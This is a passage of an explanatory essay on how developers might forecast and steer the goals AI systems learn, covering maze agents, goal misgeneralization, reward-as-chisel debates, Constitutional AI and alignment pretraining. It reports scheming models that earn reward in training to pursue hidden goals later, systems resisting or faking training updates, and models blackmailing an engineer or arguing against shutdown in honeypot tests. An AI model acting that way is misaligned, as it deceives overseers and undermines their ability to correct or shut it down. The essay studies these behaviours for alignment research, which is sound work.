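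Suppose the agent trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ is then 1 for cross and 0.5 for red, and its squared length is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. This makes α = 5/1.25 = 4, so w becomes 4 for cross and 2 for red. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives values of 4 for cross and 1 for red, so the black cross is worth 4 and the red object of a new shape is worth 1. The agent therefore chooses the red object about 5% of the time.

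Suppose a second stage uses a red ring. The ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so α is (5 − 1)/1.25 = 3.2. Ring gains 3.2, red gains 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8 and rises to 1.8, and cross stays at 4. The agent now chooses the red object about 10% of the time. The calculation reproduces the pattern in the mazes, since the agent still values crosses, values red more than before, and values rings less than the 4 it would have learned from a red ring alone.

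The principal can calculate the forecast for many setups in this way and train only the one that comes closest to the target.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of red | Chooses new red object over black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Red cross, then red cross with a black cross as distractor | 4.3 | 0 | 5.0 | 68% |
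| Red cross with a black cross as distractor from the start | 2.9 | 0 | 5.1 | 90% |

Reversing the order of the two goals seems to double the agent's preference for red, but it only moves the problem to another shape. The agent now values rings at 4 and would choose a new red object over a black ring only 10% of the time.

The distractor works much better. Let p_g, p_d and p₀ be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the distractor or neither. Apart from a common factor, the gradient is now

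(1 − p_g) × Sᵀφ_g − p_d × Sᵀφ_d

Both objects are crosses, so the pressure on cross is (1 − p_g) − p_d, which equals p₀. Only the goal is red, so the pressure on red is 0.5 × (1 − p_g). Early in training the agent often reaches neither object, and valuing crosses helps because it leads the agent to an object. Once the agent almost always reaches one of the objects, p₀ is close to 0 and nearly all the remaining pressure is on red. Rotating through many red shapes would also raise the value of red, but by the same formula it would take about ten shapes to match this single distractor.

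The distractor is less effective if the principal adds it after the agent has trained on red crosses. The agent then begins the second stage with a value of 4 for cross, and nothing in that stage lowers it, because p₀ is never negative. The principal can therefore use the forecast to choose a useful training case and decide when to introduce it.

Brown and Young did not run a search like this, but their formula, fitted only to agents trained without distractors, predicted the preferences of agents trained with them. The search relies on that kind of extrapolation.

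### Early values in language models

Early training has lasting effects in language models too. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers first, then train it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through the first stage, and some of them through the second. The models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

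The first stage largely set the models' stances, and did so quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training steps. Training it on synthetic instructions instead barely raised that probability, but raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points.

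The second stage usually changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, the second stage changed the model's stances, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. The early values had therefore persisted at least partly because the later data rarely favored different ones. The same is true of the maze agent that kept going for blue diamonds, since this tendency didn't lower its reward in mazes that contained only red crosses. A stance on immigration isn't an external target, but the result suggests that a principal shouldn't expect a later stage to remove an unwanted value unless that stage's data favor behavior that conflicts with it.

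### Several motives that fit equally well

Maze agents probably don't know that they are in training. A more capable system might, and its motives could then include wanting to do well in training. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to forecast such motives. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are parts of a system's thinking that influence its actions. Training reinforces a pattern if the actions it causes earn reward. A forecaster lists possible motives, works out how each would make the system act in training, and judges which motives training would keep as a result.

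Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motives that do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to keep influencing the system's behaviour after deployment. Schemers have a different long-term goal and earn reward in training so they can pursue it later. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

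Suppose a company trains a machine to make diamonds for an inspector. A fitness-seeking machine makes them to earn her approval. A scheming machine makes them so that the company will put it in charge of a factory, where it can make something else. A machine with a kludge of motives might like high pressures, clear stones and a particular reading on the heat probe. All three make diamonds in training. Later, the first might bribe the inspector, the second might take over the factory, and the third might stop making diamonds when the company buys a different probe. A machine that cares about diamonds is also possible, but it earns slightly less reward than the fitness-seeker whenever the inspector would have accepted a cheaper stone.

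Reward can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows for goals in general. Which motive training produces then depends on influences such as the network's inductive biases, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls "implicit priors". One such bias is toward simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge of narrower ones because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer needs to reason that earning reward serves its long-term goal and check whether it still does, and this extra reasoning may weaken if it goes unused in training.

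These considerations are reasonable, but nobody knows how to weigh them against one another. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders considers systems that seek reward only within the current training episode the most likely outcome, but concludes that it is "not obvious" which type will emerge. Anders also notes that a motive the model had before reinforcement learning might survive if the pressure against it is weak.

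*Physics of RL* tries to make the selection process more exact. Suppose a system reasons about how to earn reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn s₁ on average, and the others earn s₀, so its average reward is ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀. If training adjusts the log-odds of p, the pressure on them is

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

With an advantage of 0.3, the pressure is 0.075 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.0003 when p is 0.001. A rare motive therefore spreads very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the system gets better at the tasks without thinking about reward, so s₀ rises and the advantage may disappear. Training on many different tasks favors reward-seeking if what the system learns about earning reward carries over between tasks and its other skills do not.

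This means a principal might be able to influence the target by changing, for example, the starting model's tendency to think about reward or the variety of tasks in training. But the essay's model is untested and makes strong assumptions, such as that every attempt is one of two kinds. The essay suggests testing the model first on small language models in which researchers can measure these quantities.

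Some forecasts don't require knowing which goal an agent will learn. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It proves that an agent that learns a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. A principal could use such a forecast as a warning about a training setup, but it doesn't help them choose between the goals in the set.

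Mallen acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which he thinks might be the main influence on them. He also expects motives to change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. A principal who correctly predicted the result of training could therefore still be wrong about what the system cares about a year later.

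### What a critic learns to value

Another way to forecast a target is to look at the part of a system that evaluates plans. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, the blogger simonskade imagines a chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic uses the model's internal state to predict how much reward the reply will earn. The chatbot sends replies that the critic scores highly, so in effect it wants whatever the critic has learned to score highly.

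Training tends to give the critic a function that predicts reward well and is easy for a neural network to learn. At first the function may only detect signs that the user will say "great". With more training, it can become more complex and more accurate.

The critic might learn an honesty rule, which gives a lower score to replies that contradict what the model takes to be true. It could just as easily learn an agreement rule, which penalises replies that contradict what the user believes. The model probably already represents whether a reply contradicts what it takes to be true, because users often react badly to falsehoods, and it also represents the user's beliefs. The agreement rule fits the training data better because it reproduces people's mistakes, as with the AI trained on doctors' mistaken diagnoses. Each time a user rewards a false reply, training weakens the honesty rule and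 strengthens the agreement rule. simonskade therefore expects the agreement rule to outweigh the honesty rule, or to be the only one the critic ever learns.

The same argument applies to helpfulness. "What the user would want if they knew all the consequences" is harder to compute than "what the user will like on reading this", and it predicts reward less accurately. People may underestimate this problem because their brains seem to generate something like Byrnes's approval reward, which the imagined critic lacks.

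The critic may also learn something that no human concept describes. The natural abstractions hypothesis is less reassuring about the critic than about the world model, because a world model has to match patterns that exist in the world, while a critic only has to match the reward. It can use the world model's concept of helpfulness or combine many fragments that happened to predict reward in training. A more detailed reward, such as one from a judge that applies many criteria to varied tasks, would leave fewer combinations that fit.

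simonskade suggests two ways to make reward-seeking less likely. One is to keep the system from learning about reward, and about the people who give it. The other is to teach the critic good values early and then stop training it before it learns to value reward directly. The second method depends on timing, so the principal would need to forecast when each value forms, and nobody can do that for a chatbot. The maze results don't show that early values would last if training continued, either. The second stage there never penalised the first goal, whereas users' mistakes penalise honesty again and again.

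The analysis is explicitly a thought experiment. Current language models don't have a separate critic, and they start by learning from human writing, which probably makes human-like motives more likely. The analysis is still useful to a principal because it explains why a setup would miss its target, which suggests what to change. For example, if users' mistakes favour agreement over honesty, more accurate feedback should reduce the advantage of agreeing, though the feedback would have to be nearly perfect to remove it.

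### When a good forecast is enough

Even a perfect forecast can't help a principal reach a target that no available training setup would produce. If some setup would produce it, the principal still has to find that setup and correctly forecast its result.

In the invented maze example, training cannot produce an agent that seeks black things. Black has a saliency of 0, so training on a black cross gives cross a value of 5 and black a value of 0. Adding a red cross as a distractor would teach the agent to choose black crosses over red ones, but only by teaching it to avoid red. It would still have no preference between a black cross and a green one. The principal would need a different network or a different target. The real agents learned something about black, but less than about any other feature.

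The compute needed for a search depends mostly on whether a forecast takes less compute than a training run. Each stage has one of 12 possible goals and either no distractor or one of 15 other objects, which gives 12 × 16 = 192 possible stages, 36,864 two-stage setups and about 7 million three-stage ones. A computer can work through a great many of these with Brown and Young's formula, while each real stage takes 3 million training steps. Researchers can forecast some changes in a language model's traits from its training data, but no equally complete formula exists for language models, so much of a search on them would have to consist of real training runs.

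Searching for a setup that produces the target also requires more accurate forecasts than predicting the result of a single setup, especially when few setups work. Suppose one setup in 1,000 works, and forecasts are correct for 90% of the setups that work and 90% of those that don't. The one that works will probably get a favourable forecast, but so will about 100 of the others. A setup with a favourable forecast therefore has only about a 1% chance of producing the target. Forecasting is still useful because it cuts the number of setups worth trying from 1,000 to about 100, but the principal has to train many of those and needs a reliable test of what each system learned.

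Finally, the setup that a principal wants may be unlike any that the forecaster has studied. Brown and Young's formula worked fairly well across a small change of this kind. On held-out pipelines, its error was 42% of the error from giving every outcome an equal chance, rising to 49% when they fitted it to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage ones. The change from a weak system to one that could seize power is much larger. simonskade calls it the distributional leap and points out that nobody can safely test a forecast about the more powerful system, because a failure might be irreversible. Fitness-seekers, schemers and some kludges may all behave as the principal hopes in every case that developers can test, so even perfect forecasts in those cases would be weak evidence about which of them a training run had produced.

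## Selecting the target through examples and rewards

The oldest way to influence what a system learns to pursue is to choose its training cases. A disambiguating example is a case in which a system pursuing the intended target behaves differently from one pursuing a proxy, so the two can receive different rewards. The black cross distractor in the invented maze was one, because an agent that simply pursued crosses would sometimes go to the wrong object. A moissanite on the inspector's tray is another, as long as the inspector can tell that it isn't a diamond.

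### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on such examples, using the simple video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

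They then trained several agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

Counting coins is a poor way to measure this failure, since an agent that runs to the right will touch some by accident. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the original training on 100,000 levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

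How much variety an agent needs depends on the task, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply generally. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

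A principal may also be wrong about what the proxy is. The CoinRun agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. But its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing at the wall. Putting the coin in the middle of the level separates it from both proxies, but not from "any round, shiny thing". That would take another case, with a shiny disc that earns nothing.

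### One case in a hundred

Suppose 1% of training episodes are disambiguating, and in each of them pursuing the proxy earns 1 point less than pursuing the intended goal. In the other 99%, pursuing either goal earns the same reward. Pursuing the intended goal therefore earns only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 points more per episode on average.

Noise can easily hide such a small difference. Suppose luck makes the reward vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer who compares two agents, one with each goal, needs about 80,000 episodes of each before the difference is twice its standard error. If the developer compares them only in disambiguating episodes, where the difference is 1 point, 8 episodes of each are enough.

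Training has the same difficulty. If it updates the network after every 100 episodes, about 37% of the updates (0.99^100) will include no disambiguating episode, so they won't favour the intended goal over the proxy. Training can still select the intended goal if it lasts long enough, because a small advantage adds up over many updates. But developers often stop when the score stops improving, and an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly is already within 0.01 points of the maximum.

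Which goal the agent learns first also matters. If the coin is moved in one episode out of 100, and an agent that already runs right in every level goes for the moved coin in only one of every 100 such episodes, it would discover the better behaviour only once in 10,000 episodes. An agent that first learns to seek the coin doesn't have this problem, because it earns full reward in every level.

The developer can address this by making disambiguating cases more common. If they make up 20% of cases, the advantage rises to 0.2 points, and the developer needs about 200 episodes of each agent for the comparison instead of 80,000. But the developer has to know which cases are disambiguating, and that usually means guessing the proxy.

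### Letting an adversary find the cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that doesn't require this guess. An agent's regret in a level is the best average reward that any policy could earn there minus what the agent earns. Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

| Maze | The mouse earns | Best possible | Regret |
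|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese somewhere else | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, picks those with high regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes like the one in the middle row, and the mouse will lose reward until it changes its goal. An adversary that picked levels with low reward would be less useful, because it could fill training with mazes that nobody can solve.

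Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each kind of training. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. If only 1% of the training levels are disambiguating, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. Now suppose 90% of the levels after training are disambiguating, and the proxy loses more than 0.8 in each. The agent then loses more than 0.72 on average. Minimax regret training instead minimises the highest regret that any mix of levels could produce. The lowest possible value is 0, since some policy is best in every level. An agent within 0.02 of that value loses at most 0.02 on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets after training. (The bound is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level.)

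They tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of disambiguating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. They also tried two adversaries. One stores high-regret mazes and replays them, and the other also makes small random changes to the stored mazes. In the corner mazes, every version of the method produced the right goal at 1%, and some versions did so at lower shares. When the editing adversary was given the exact regret, training with it produced the right goal in all three kinds of maze at every share above zero that they tested.

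The method fails when the adversary can't find the right levels. It can't replay a maze that has never turned up, and in the main experiments the edits couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a disambiguating one. In experiments that allowed such edits, the method could work even if the original training levels included no disambiguating ones.

It also fails when the adversary's estimate of regret is wrong. To calculate the exact regret, the researchers had to solve each maze by computer, and nobody can do the equivalent for most real tasks. A simpler estimate treats the highest score the agent has ever earned in a level as the best possible score. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in mazes where the mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn reward. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the disambiguating ones had 10 keys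 and 3 chests. The mouse rarely got a high score in the disambiguating mazes by chance, so the estimate understated its regret there.

The researchers assume that the reward is correct even in rare cases. If it isn't, the adversary could make matters worse. Suppose the diamond inspector can't tell moissanite from diamond, and the adversary offers a workshop with materials for moissanite but not for diamond. A machine whose goal is to make diamonds produces nothing and earns a reward of 0, although moissanite would have earned 1. Its regret is 1, so the adversary will keep choosing such workshops until the machine learns to make moissanite.

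### Contrast cases for a diamond-seeking robot

Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes a full training plan built around disambiguating examples. He calls it a story with many invented details. In the story, the finished AI takes over the world to make diamonds, but that doesn't matter for his purposes because he uses the story only to test whether a developer can produce a chosen target.

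The plan begins with a large network that learns to predict images, text and other data, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people. The data for both stages includes more diamonds than usual, and some of the people being imitated walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects this to give the network a concept of diamond, which the rewards will then strengthen.

The developer then rewards the robot for approaching a diamond and penalises it for approaching anything else. The other objects include a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object and a small object that isn't a diamond. The robot would be penalised for following the rule "approach shiny things" with the white object, "approach gems" with the sapphire, or "approach objects" with the chairs. Turner suggests that the developer could also inspect the network and adjust the scenes until only its internal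 signal for diamond separates the rewarded cases from the others.

The developer then sets harder tasks, such as winning at simulated chess and finding the way through real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. The developer also offers gambles, penalizing the robot for choosing two certain diamonds and rewarding it for choosing a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This is supposed to teach it to prefer plans that lead to more diamonds.

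The contrast cases have to come early, before the robot knows that anyone is training it. At that stage it acts on whatever attracts it, so the penalty changes the attraction itself. Turner calls such updates "honest". A robot that liked shiny things and understood training could avoid the white object just to stop the developer from changing its values. Once the robot understands training, it can also be expected to resist updates that would weaken a strong wish for diamonds, which helps the principal only if the early value was right.

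The plan therefore depends on early training having a lasting effect. Early training had one in the small maze agents whose results latent policy gradients predict, but one commenter on Turner's essay doubts that it would in very large networks, because each update moves a larger network less and the order of updates may matter less too. The commenter also notes that larger networks usually train on more data, which might preserve the effect. Turner expects small networks to be informative about the early stages of large ones. He cites experiments in which image classifiers with different designs learned examples in much the same order. The experiments are some evidence about how concepts form, but they don't show that an early value would survive years of later training.

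Turner himself lists other open questions, such as how to make sure that the concept forms, that it becomes a motive, and that the motive survives when the system learns what kind of thing it is. For example, a system that has always thought of itself as a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and "being near diamonds" would then no longer have a clear meaning.

### What else the training would promote

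Soares replied in October 2022 with a broader version of his argument about niceness. He argues that a robot trained only on tasks about diamonds would never learn to think. Once the developer adds tasks that require thinking, the rewards also promote goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the robot's goals about diamonds may split into liking glitter, liking stones with a certain cut, and liking to be near diamonds.

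He expects the main trouble to come when the system becomes intelligent enough to reflect on these goals and resolve the conflicts between them. He compares it to a person who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but after some thought the person may side with the unease. Similarly, the system's wish for diamonds may not remain after it reflects, even if that wish is its strongest motive during training.

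In the discussion below Soares's reply, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner answers that his plan already includes tasks that require thinking and that each end with a diamond. He agrees that other motives will form, but expects them to exist alongside the wish for diamonds, not replace it. If that wish is strong when the system settles conflicts between its motives, it will weigh against any settlement that leads to no diamonds. Soares also objects that the original problem was to build an AI that reliably maximises diamonds, and Turner replies that he never tried to solve that problem. He considers a system with a single goal unnatural and would be content with one that makes many diamonds among other things.

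Turner's argument relies on diamonds being present every time the system gets a reward, whereas skill at mazes helps only in mazes. But curiosity and planning help in nearly every difficult task, so training could strengthen them about as often. One commenter adds that the motives most likely to survive reflection are those most closely tied to the part of the system that does the reflecting, and that these may be the wish to investigate or to gain power. This seems to be the strongest objection to the plan, because the contrast cases separate diamonds from other objects but not from motives of this kind.

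Another commenter suggests training the system while it reflects, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That could work on a system that doesn't yet understand training, but one that does could report that conclusion without having reached it. A third commenter proposes steering by trial and error, training a million systems with different rewards and learning from the differences. The commenter worries that the systems that seem best may only be better at lying, and concludes that the proposal depends on reliable tools for looking inside them.

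The two sides also disagree about human beings. One commenter asks whether people will stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, just because evolution gave them curiosity and a desire for sex instead of a single desire to spread their genes. Another answers that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and often spend the resources on other things they want. The example fits both Turner's claim that a motive can survive among many others, since most people in rich countries still have children, and Soares's claim that the other motives can take most of the resources.

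### A grade or a shaping signal

Turner and many of his critics disagree about what reward is for. Some researchers treat it as a grade. They want to write an objective that captures what people want, then train the system on it so that the system adopts it as its only goal. A capable system with that goal would search for the plan with the highest grade, so the objective has to grade every plan the system could think of correctly, including plans no person has considered.

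Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues that developers don't need such an objective and probably can't write one. A system that wants a high grade for diamonds, rather than diamonds themselves, will look for mistakes in the grading. Turner prefers to think of reward as a chisel that changes the network a little each time it is used. The reward therefore doesn't have to describe the goal. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, only because this is a step towards standing.

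On this view, a developer doesn't have to decide how to score a superintelligent system's plan to build a high-tech factory. By then the system could set its own learning rate to zero, so the score would have no effect on it. Turner concludes that developers should concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, when the system is also easier to supervise.

In the essay's dialogue, an imagined defender of grading points out that some objectives are harder to exploit than others and that developers know much more about controlling rewards than about controlling learned values. Turner accepts the second point, and doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of how rewards produce values by the time they need one. But he argues that getting a system to adopt an objective exactly would require the same understanding. He does not object to simply rewarding a chess program for winning,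 because the rules define a win exactly and a computer can check it.

Turner seems right that a reward can be useful without fully describing the target. However, his view makes the principal more dependent on forecasts. Someone who treats reward as a grade can at least check the objective for errors before training starts. If reward is a chisel, the principal can't tell from its content what the system will want, and needs to know which training setups produce which targets. On either view, rewards must also be accurate in the situations the system meets while its values are forming.

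### Correcting desires too little or too much

Byrnes studies learners that keep changing after they start acting in the world. In people, older brain circuits send reward signals throughout life while the rest of the brain learns. In 2020, he called such a system a "steered optimizer". Its developer can respond to what it is learning, whereas evolution could only select among finished designs. But the reward has to reinforce the right thought at the right moment, and the circuit or program that sends it may understand far less than the learner does. The learner may also notice the steering and avoid it, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug because they know it would change what they want.

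In 2025, Byrnes described two opposite ways such steering can go wrong. If the reward keeps correcting the learner's desires for too long, they come to match the reward function, including its mistakes. A machine that wanted diamonds would learn to want moissanite if an inspector accidentally approved a few pieces. If the correction stops too soon, the desires stay as they were, and nothing guides the learner when it meets something new. The same machine might have to decide whether a crystal of pure carbon-13 counts as diamond, and its answer would depend on details of its earlier training that nobody chose.

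The simplest compromise is to stop all changes to the learner's desires at a certain time, much as simonskade suggested for the chatbot's critic. Byrnes thinks this is too crude, and that it would be better to block only certain kinds of change in certain situations. For example, the machine could keep learning that a new press is useful for making diamonds, but be prevented from learning to value a photograph of a diamond as much as a real one. Someone would still have to write a rule to distinguish the two kinds of learning, which requires much of the same knowledge as specifying the target.

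### When raters make the same mistake

All these methods rely on someone or something to judge which behaviour to reward. Turner thinks his plan can tolerate some mistakes. If the developer occasionally rewards the robot when it isn't approaching a diamond, the robot may acquire a few weak habits, such as turning round near walls, but keep its main motive. That is plausible when the mistakes are random, because no simple rule predicts them. Regular mistakes are more dangerous because a system can learn them, as in the example of the doctors' diagnoses.

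Suppose 10% of ratings are random slips, and the inspector also believes that moissanite is diamond. One rule the system could learn is "diamonds deserve approval", and another is "diamonds and moissanite deserve approval". The probability that the inspector approves a moissanite is 0.9 under the second rule and 0.1 under the first. By Bayes' rule, each such approval makes the second rule nine times more likely relative to the first. Even if the second rule started out a million times less likely because it is more complicated, seven approvals would put it ahead, since 9^7 is about 4.8 million. If one stone in 50 is a moissanite, that takes about 400 ratings. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it also favours a rule that fits the data better.

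Turner replies that the robot has a concept of diamond from its earlier training but has never seen anyone rate its behaviour, so the first rewards should teach it to care about diamonds. He imagines watching it approach objects only 50 to 1,000 times at this stage. One critic answers that the robot can learn a regular mistake in the ratings without a concept of rating, as long as the mistake has a simple description, and "diamond or moissanite" is hardly more complicated than "diamond". The critic adds that the robot also has to learn whether to approach diamonds, own them or make them, because "diamond" alone isn't a complete goal.

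The early order of learning may well help a robot that looks at stones, because mistakes there are rare and an expert can find most of them. It is less likely to help with cooperation, because people regularly approve of flattery and confident answers. More ratings from the same people would only give the system more evidence that the target is "what raters approve". Raters with different weaknesses would help, because one may reject what another wrongly accepts, but a mistake they all share will look exactly like part of the target.

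## Selecting the target through written descriptions

If every rater mistakes moissanite for diamond, more ratings can't teach a system the difference, but a written description might. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and by the end it usually has concepts such as diamond, honesty and cooperation. A developer can write down which concept the system should care about, then use fine-tuning to connect it to behaviour. For example, the sentence "the assistant wants real diamonds, even when the inspector would accept a cheaper stone" separates the target, real diamonds, from the proxy, the inspector's approval, without anyone having to include a moissanite in training.

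In Bayesian terms, the text makes the intended rule more probable before the first rating arrives. Ratings can still outweigh that advantage, just as seven mistaken approvals overcame odds of a million to one in the inspector example. How well a text steers a model therefore depends on how large a shift it produces and how much later training that shift can withstand.

### Turning a constitution into training data

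A model's constitution is a document that sets out how the model should behave. It has no effect on the model until a developer turns it into training data. Juggins describes how Anthropic did this in the original version of its Constitutional AI method. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests for harmful material, then revised its answers to fit principles from the constitution. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, a model ranked pairs of answers by the same principles. Anthropic used these rankings, along with human rankings of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which is a network that scores answers. It then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

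Constitutional AI replaces human raters on questions of harm with a model that applies written principles. People can read and dispute the principles, but the assistant being trained can still learn any mistake the model regularly makes in applying them, just as it could learn human raters' regular mistakes.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment works similarly, using a document called the Model Spec instead of a constitution, and trains the model to reason about the rules before it answers. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method. The model drafts an answer with 8 to 15 principles in its prompt. A larger model, GPT-4.1, considers whether a revision could better satisfy any of the principles, then decides whether to keep or revise the draft. The smaller model then learns to imitate this reasoning from examples, two thirds of which end in a revision so that it gets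 used to attempting revisions. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. Such methods partly follow Demski's suggestion that developers give feedback on how a system reasons as well as on what it outputs.

### Reasons and actions

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude, its family of language models. The researchers used three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

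They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then added an instruction to the prompt, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, generated new answers, and deleted the instruction before training. In these answers, the model more often explained its ethical reasons for refusing. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate on the three tests (a token is a word or part of a word).

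| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals that give ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting for a principal, because the advice data looks very different from the tests. The tests give the model itself a dilemma it can act on, whereas in the advice data a user faces the dilemma, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted and improved the user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

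The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test alone would have made the two models look equally safe.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating behaviour alone, and that doing both works best. But the rewrite may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model on maths problems whose final answers appeared in a box, then asked it other kinds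 of question, such as what to give someone as a present. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also included a first-person sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%.

The effect remained when the training gave the model no credit for producing the boxed answer itself, so stating a policy can spread a behaviour beyond the cases that demonstrate it. But a sentence unrelated to boxes, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%. That is 62% of the improvement without any reason being given, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Other irrelevant sentences helped less. An experimenter who compared only "examples" with "examples and reasons" would have overestimated the effect of the reasons.

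They found a similar pattern with richer behaviours. Models trained on explicit arguments for animal welfare showed more concern for animals in new situations, and models trained on explicit arguments for their own continued operation argued harder against being shut down. Giving reasons therefore seems to strengthen whatever target the developer argues for, including a bad one.

Training on behaviour can also generalise well when it is varied enough. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that harmlessness training helped more on the honeypots when some of its prompts listed software tools, even though the model never needed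 them. The 10,000 refusals may therefore have failed as much because they were so alike as because they lacked reasons.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

A model can also learn from text that is neither addressed to it nor an example conversation. Pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction and research about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. A model that plays the role of an AI assistant may therefore behave as AI systems usually do in those texts. Some researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

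In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One trained on ordinary data and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents were based on some of these scenarios, with nearly 3,000 documents per scenario for each of the two models. The remaining scenarios had no matching documents.

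| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
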